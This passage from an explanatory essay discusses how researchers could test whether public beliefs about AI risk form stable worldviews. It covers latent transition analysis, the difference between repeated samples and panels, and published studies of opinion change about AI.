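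Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. A random sample of 3,000 adults would average 94 people per combination, enough to tell rare combinations from common ones. Researchers should also ask the same questions of a large sample of AI researchers, who are more likely to have considered the later stages of AI development. Both groups need a "don't know" option.

Some combinations of answers will be more common than others even if the schools don't exist, because some answers are popular and some beliefs are related. Researchers should compare the number of people in each combination with the number that a model with one or two continuous dimensions would predict. The evidence for the schools would be strong if most people gave the answers of a few schools, and combinations that mix the schools' answers were much rarer than the model predicted. If many people expected superintelligence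 and feared losing control but opposed a halt, or doubted superintelligence but wanted strict rules, the schools would describe what some advocates argue but not how most people's beliefs fit together.

The survey should also ask people who oppose a halt why they oppose it. Some may think the danger is small, some that a rival would carry on, and some that a halt would backfire. They would all give the same answer about a halt, but only the first reason concerns how dangerous AI is.

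## Whether the groups, and the people in them, stay the same over time

A single survey of this kind would show which combinations of beliefs are common now, but not whether they last. Researchers who repeat it can find three kinds of stability. Average opinion can stay level, the same groups can reappear when researchers analyse the new answers from scratch, and individuals can stay in the same groups. News reports about a steady or shifting public usually refer to averages. But worldviews are held by individuals, so the claim that people have them depends mainly on whether individuals stay in the same group.

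### The same totals, different people

Suppose researchers question 100 people twice, a year apart, and sort them into the same three groups each time.

| Group in first year | Worried in second year | Mixed in second year | Hopeful in second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 28 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Mixed | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Hopeful | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The groups are the same size in both years, but 40 of the 100 people changed groups, and only 8 of the 20 hopeful people stayed in theirs. If membership in the two years were unrelated, about 36 people would have ended up in the same group by chance. That 60 did is evidence of some persistence, but not of stable groups.

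Researchers who question a new sample each year learn only the totals, so they would miss all of this movement.

### Estimating real movement

Even a survey that returns to the same people can exaggerate how many change groups, because researchers put some people in the wrong group. In the earlier example of a worried and an unworried group, sorting people by their answers to three yes-or-no questions put 10.4% in the wrong group. If nobody changed groups and the errors in the two years were unrelated, about 19% of people (2 × 0.104 × 0.896) would still seem to switch.

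Latent transition analysis extends latent class analysis to deal with this problem. According to *Piecewise modeling for longitudinal psychological research*, a tutorial, it has a measurement part, which identifies groups at each wave of the survey, and a structural part, which describes movement between them. For two waves, the probability of a person's two sets of answers is

P(y₁, y₂) = Σⱼ Σₖ πⱼ × τⱼₖ × P(y₁ | j) × P(y₂ | k),

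where πⱼ is the share of people who start in group j, and τⱼₖ is the probability that a member of group j is in group k by the second wave. The last two terms are the probabilities of the answers given those groups. In the table, if every placement were correct, τ from worried to mixed would be 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2.

The model allows for people being placed in the wrong class, so it can separate real switches from apparent ones. If 30% of people in the two-class example seemed to switch, only about 18% would really have done so.

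Researchers first have to check that the groups mean the same thing in each wave. In *What if parental love is conditional …?*, a study of children's self-esteem, researchers tested whether each wave had the same number of groups, then whether the groups had the same average answers, the same spread of answers and the same sizes. They required the same number of groups and the same average answers before going further, and they estimated how many children had changed groups only after all these checks. *Latent transition analysis in organizational psychology* notes that researchers can also look for characteristics that explain who moves.

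If the groups are divisions of a continuum, people near a cut-off can change groups even when their outlook has barely changed.

### Repeated surveys of different people

Most repeat surveys of opinion on AI use new respondents each time. The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and compared the results with those in its 2022 report. That earlier report covered the survey that Bao and colleagues had used to find five segments. A different company supplied the respondents for the 2025 survey, and the new report does not describe re-interviewing anyone.

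The researchers found similar trends, including little difference between the parties, but perceived risk and benefit had both risen. In 2025, 86% thought AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it at least somewhat beneficial, both about ten points more than in 2020. So at least 61% of the new sample gave both answers, compared with at least 41% in 2020. The earlier question asked about "democratic society", so the comparison is rough. The new report doesn't include a latent class analysis, so it doesn't show whether the five segments reappeared.

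British opinion changed differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. Since the first survey in 2022–23, perceived benefits had stayed much the same for most uses of AI, but concern had risen. Concern about using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare, for example, rose from 44% to 59%. The institute states that it surveyed different people each time, and it treats the comparison as a sign of trends, not proof of change. Supporters of these uses may have developed doubts while still seeing the benefits, but only interviewing the same people repeatedly could confirm that.

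*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared separate samples of about 1,500 people in Switzerland from early 2022 and summer 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" across several kinds of decision rose from 23% to 30%. This is good evidence that average opinion moved, but far more than seven in a hundred people could have changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

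The Annenberg surveys of 2023 to 2025, which Walter and colleagues used to study views of scientists, come closer to tracking the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes the respondents as members of a standing panel, so some may have answered in more than one year. But its finding that average views of AI science and scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 does not show whether individuals changed their views.

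An average can stay level even when opinion shifts. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of people telling Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who were more concerned rose from 37% to 51%. Yet *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) gives the mean answer to Pew's question as 2.27 in 2021, 2.31 in 2022 and 2.27 in 2024. These means fit Pew's published percentages only if "more excited" is coded as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally concerned and excited" as 3. This coding doesn't rank the answers from less to more of anything, and it makes the changes between 2021 and 2024 cancel out in the mean.

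The same paper explains that it is hard to tell from Pew's surveys whether the groups reappear, because six of the eight items in the paper's main model appeared in too few waves to repeat the analysis.

### Four classes in Latin America

*Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) is the largest study to combine latent classes with repeated surveys. It uses answers from 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries, interviewed in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. Individuals could not be followed over time because each year's survey used a new sample of the public.

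The classes group people by demographic characteristics, economic outlook, politics and trust in institutions. The question on whether AI or robots would take jobs was not used to form them, so the differences in fear between classes are not a product of how people were sorted. The table combines people who agreed and people who strongly agreed that jobs were at risk.

| Class | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
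|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Institutionalists | 76% | 83% | 42% | 45% |
| Disillusioned Pessimists | 74% | 85% | 48% | 48% |
| Moderate Progressives | 76% | 84% | 45% | 49% |
| Distrustful Urbanites | 79% | 84% | 47% | 48% |

The classes are never more than six points apart, although some of the differences are statistically significant in such a large sample. This agrees with Flanders and Nungsari's finding that groups based on broad values differ little in their opinions of AI.

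The differences between years are far larger. Agreement fell by 37 to 41 points in every class between 2018 and 2020, but the question also changed, so these results cannot show how much fear really fell. The 2017 question was whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. The 2018 question was whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and the 2020 question was whether they would take the respondent's own workplace within ten years. The answer options may have differed too, since nobody appears under "strongly disagree" in 2018. Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge that the wording probably inflated the 2018 figure.

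The researchers nevertheless conclude that the classes capture "stable attitudinal configurations". But they report one set of four classes for all the years, so the same classes appear each year by construction, as the Six Americas do in climate surveys. To test whether the classes reappear, they would need to fit the model to each year separately. BIC kept improving up to ten classes, the largest number they tried, so they chose four for clarity and ease of interpretation.

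Even the order of the classes varies between surveys. The Disillusioned Pessimists had the largest share of people who strongly agreed in the last three surveys, but in 2017 they had the lowest overall agreement of the four classes, although Cremaschi and colleagues describe them as consistently the most fearful.

### Returning to the same people

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can reveal changes that an overall score would hide. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their positive and negative attitudes to AI both declined, while they reported becoming more dependent on it. An overall score that subtracted negative attitudes from positive ones could have shown little change. In a typology based on both attitudes, some of these people might have moved from ambivalent towards indifferent.

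For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger panel of 8,806 people in six European countries over three waves. They separated lasting differences between people from changes within the same person, and found that people with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, were more positive about AI. This suggests that opinions of AI depend partly on lasting differences between people. The study does not show whether people stay in distinct groups, because the researchers analysed attitude scores, not types of people.

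One small study did apply latent transition analysis to AI. *Exploring changing profiles of students' adoption and diffusion of using ChatGPT* surveyed 174 secondary school pupils three times and found four profiles, called Resistant, Cautious, Practical and Innovator. Pupils moved in both directions between accepting and resisting ChatGPT. But at its smallest, the Resistant profile contained 7% of the sample, or about 12 pupils, too few to estimate precisely which profiles its members moved to. The profiles also concern the use of ChatGPT for learning, and a pupil could easily come to like it as a study aid without changing their mind about AI's dangers.

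Panels can also mislead when people drop out or when repeated interviews affect their answers. In *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), an interview study of AI in museums, the number of participants fell from 23 to 19 over three years. Both collection researchers left, one of whom had strongly resisted AI, so resistance in the group could appear to soften without anyone changing their mind. The paper also warns that yearly interviews may prompt people to think more about AI or to rehearse a story of personal growth. A panel on existential risk would face the same problems, particularly if people who considered the subject absurd stopped answering.

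More evidence may come soon from Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, who questioned an American sample about generative AI six times between September 2024 and July 2025. They have finished collecting the data and are still analysing it.

Magistro's new project will track the four types of economic belief that Borwein and colleagues found in 2023. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding it, YouGov will run a four-minute survey in four waves over 18 months, with 2,000 people in each wave. The foundation says the project will provide a longitudinal dataset where none exists, but neither its summary nor Magistro's announcement specifies that the same people will take part each time. The project will examine how common each type is, how trends differ between parties, and whether support for policies changes along with the types.

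Fresh samples would be enough to answer those questions. With 2,000 people, the margin of error for a type that includes 30% of the public is about two points either way, before allowing for weighting and for people assigned to the wrong type, so the project should detect moderate changes in size. But if Substituters grew by five points, fresh samples wouldn't show whether Complementers had lost faith in AI and switched theories, or people who were unsure had formed a theory for the first time. Magistro could tell which had happened by re-interviewing even some of the respondents.

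| Study | Same people each time? | Did researchers compare groups over time? |
|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | No sign of it | No |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | No | No |
| Baumann and colleagues | No | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Standing panel, but the result concerns averages | No |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | No | One set of classes for all years |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | Yes | No |
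| Koivula and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *Exploring changing profiles of students' adoption and diffusion of using ChatGPT* | Yes | Yes, four profiles |
| Magistro's project | Not stated | Planned, for four types |

### What an article or a talk can change

If beliefs about AI risk form a stable worldview, a short text should not change them much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans. Most read one of two versions of neutral articles about AI. One described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording had little or no effect on almost all the opinions the researchers measured.

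Another 97 people read articles on AI's catastrophic risks, and their opinion of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but part of that change could be because the questions on testing were different before and after the reading. The questions on loss of human control also differed, and that result was inconclusive. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in people's general opinion of AI than for a change in their beliefs about particular dangers.

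A live event changed some people's beliefs about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment before the event, and again after it. The second time, 29 chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

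The change depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs. People's views may change less as they learn more, which would also fit the small changes in Field's reading experiment with AI experts.

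Ten experts are too few to establish this, though, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Most importantly, they answered the second survey immediately after the talk. The effect of Battiston and colleagues' messages about jobs had faded two months later, so the newcomers at Harvard may also have moved back toward their earlier views.

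### A new forecast or a new worldview

The best evidence on whether individual experts change their views comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked a panel of forecasters in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10.

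Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Individual forecasts changed more than these averages suggest because, as in the table of 100 people, much of the movement cancelled out. While 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

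The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good or bad, so a forecaster who moves from 8 to 9 could have become more hopeful, more afraid or both. The survey also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Among those who assumed it would come before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Despite the title, the institute gives no earlier answers to that question, so these dates don't show whether anyone's timeline changed.

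Other forecasters have published a series of dates for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named individuals because an average can change when different people take part. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier dates in 2026. They could have done this without changing their theory of what would happen once AI began to improve itself. Such revisions can move someone from one type to another and back again if a typology sorts people by whether they expect AGI before a particular year.

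The same question arises with a larger revision, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

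This is a new forecast, but whether it is also a new worldview depends on how Patel reached it. Someone who had always thought that rapid progress in mathematics would soon spread to other fields could move the date without revising any deeper assumption. But a person who stopped seeing mathematics as a special case would have changed how they interpret evidence, which is closer to a change of worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose theory allows for breakthroughs in capabilities, could accept the same results in mathematics and keep both their forecast and their worldview.

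We can't infer what a person thinks about AI's dangers or remedies from a change in their forecast or the reason for it. To find out, researchers could ask the same people, before and after they revise their forecasts, to suppose that AI will match the best experts by 2030. They could then ask how likely humans would be to lose control of it and what governments should do. If a person's expected date moved by ten years but their answers stayed the same, their forecast would have changed without changing their views on danger or remedies.
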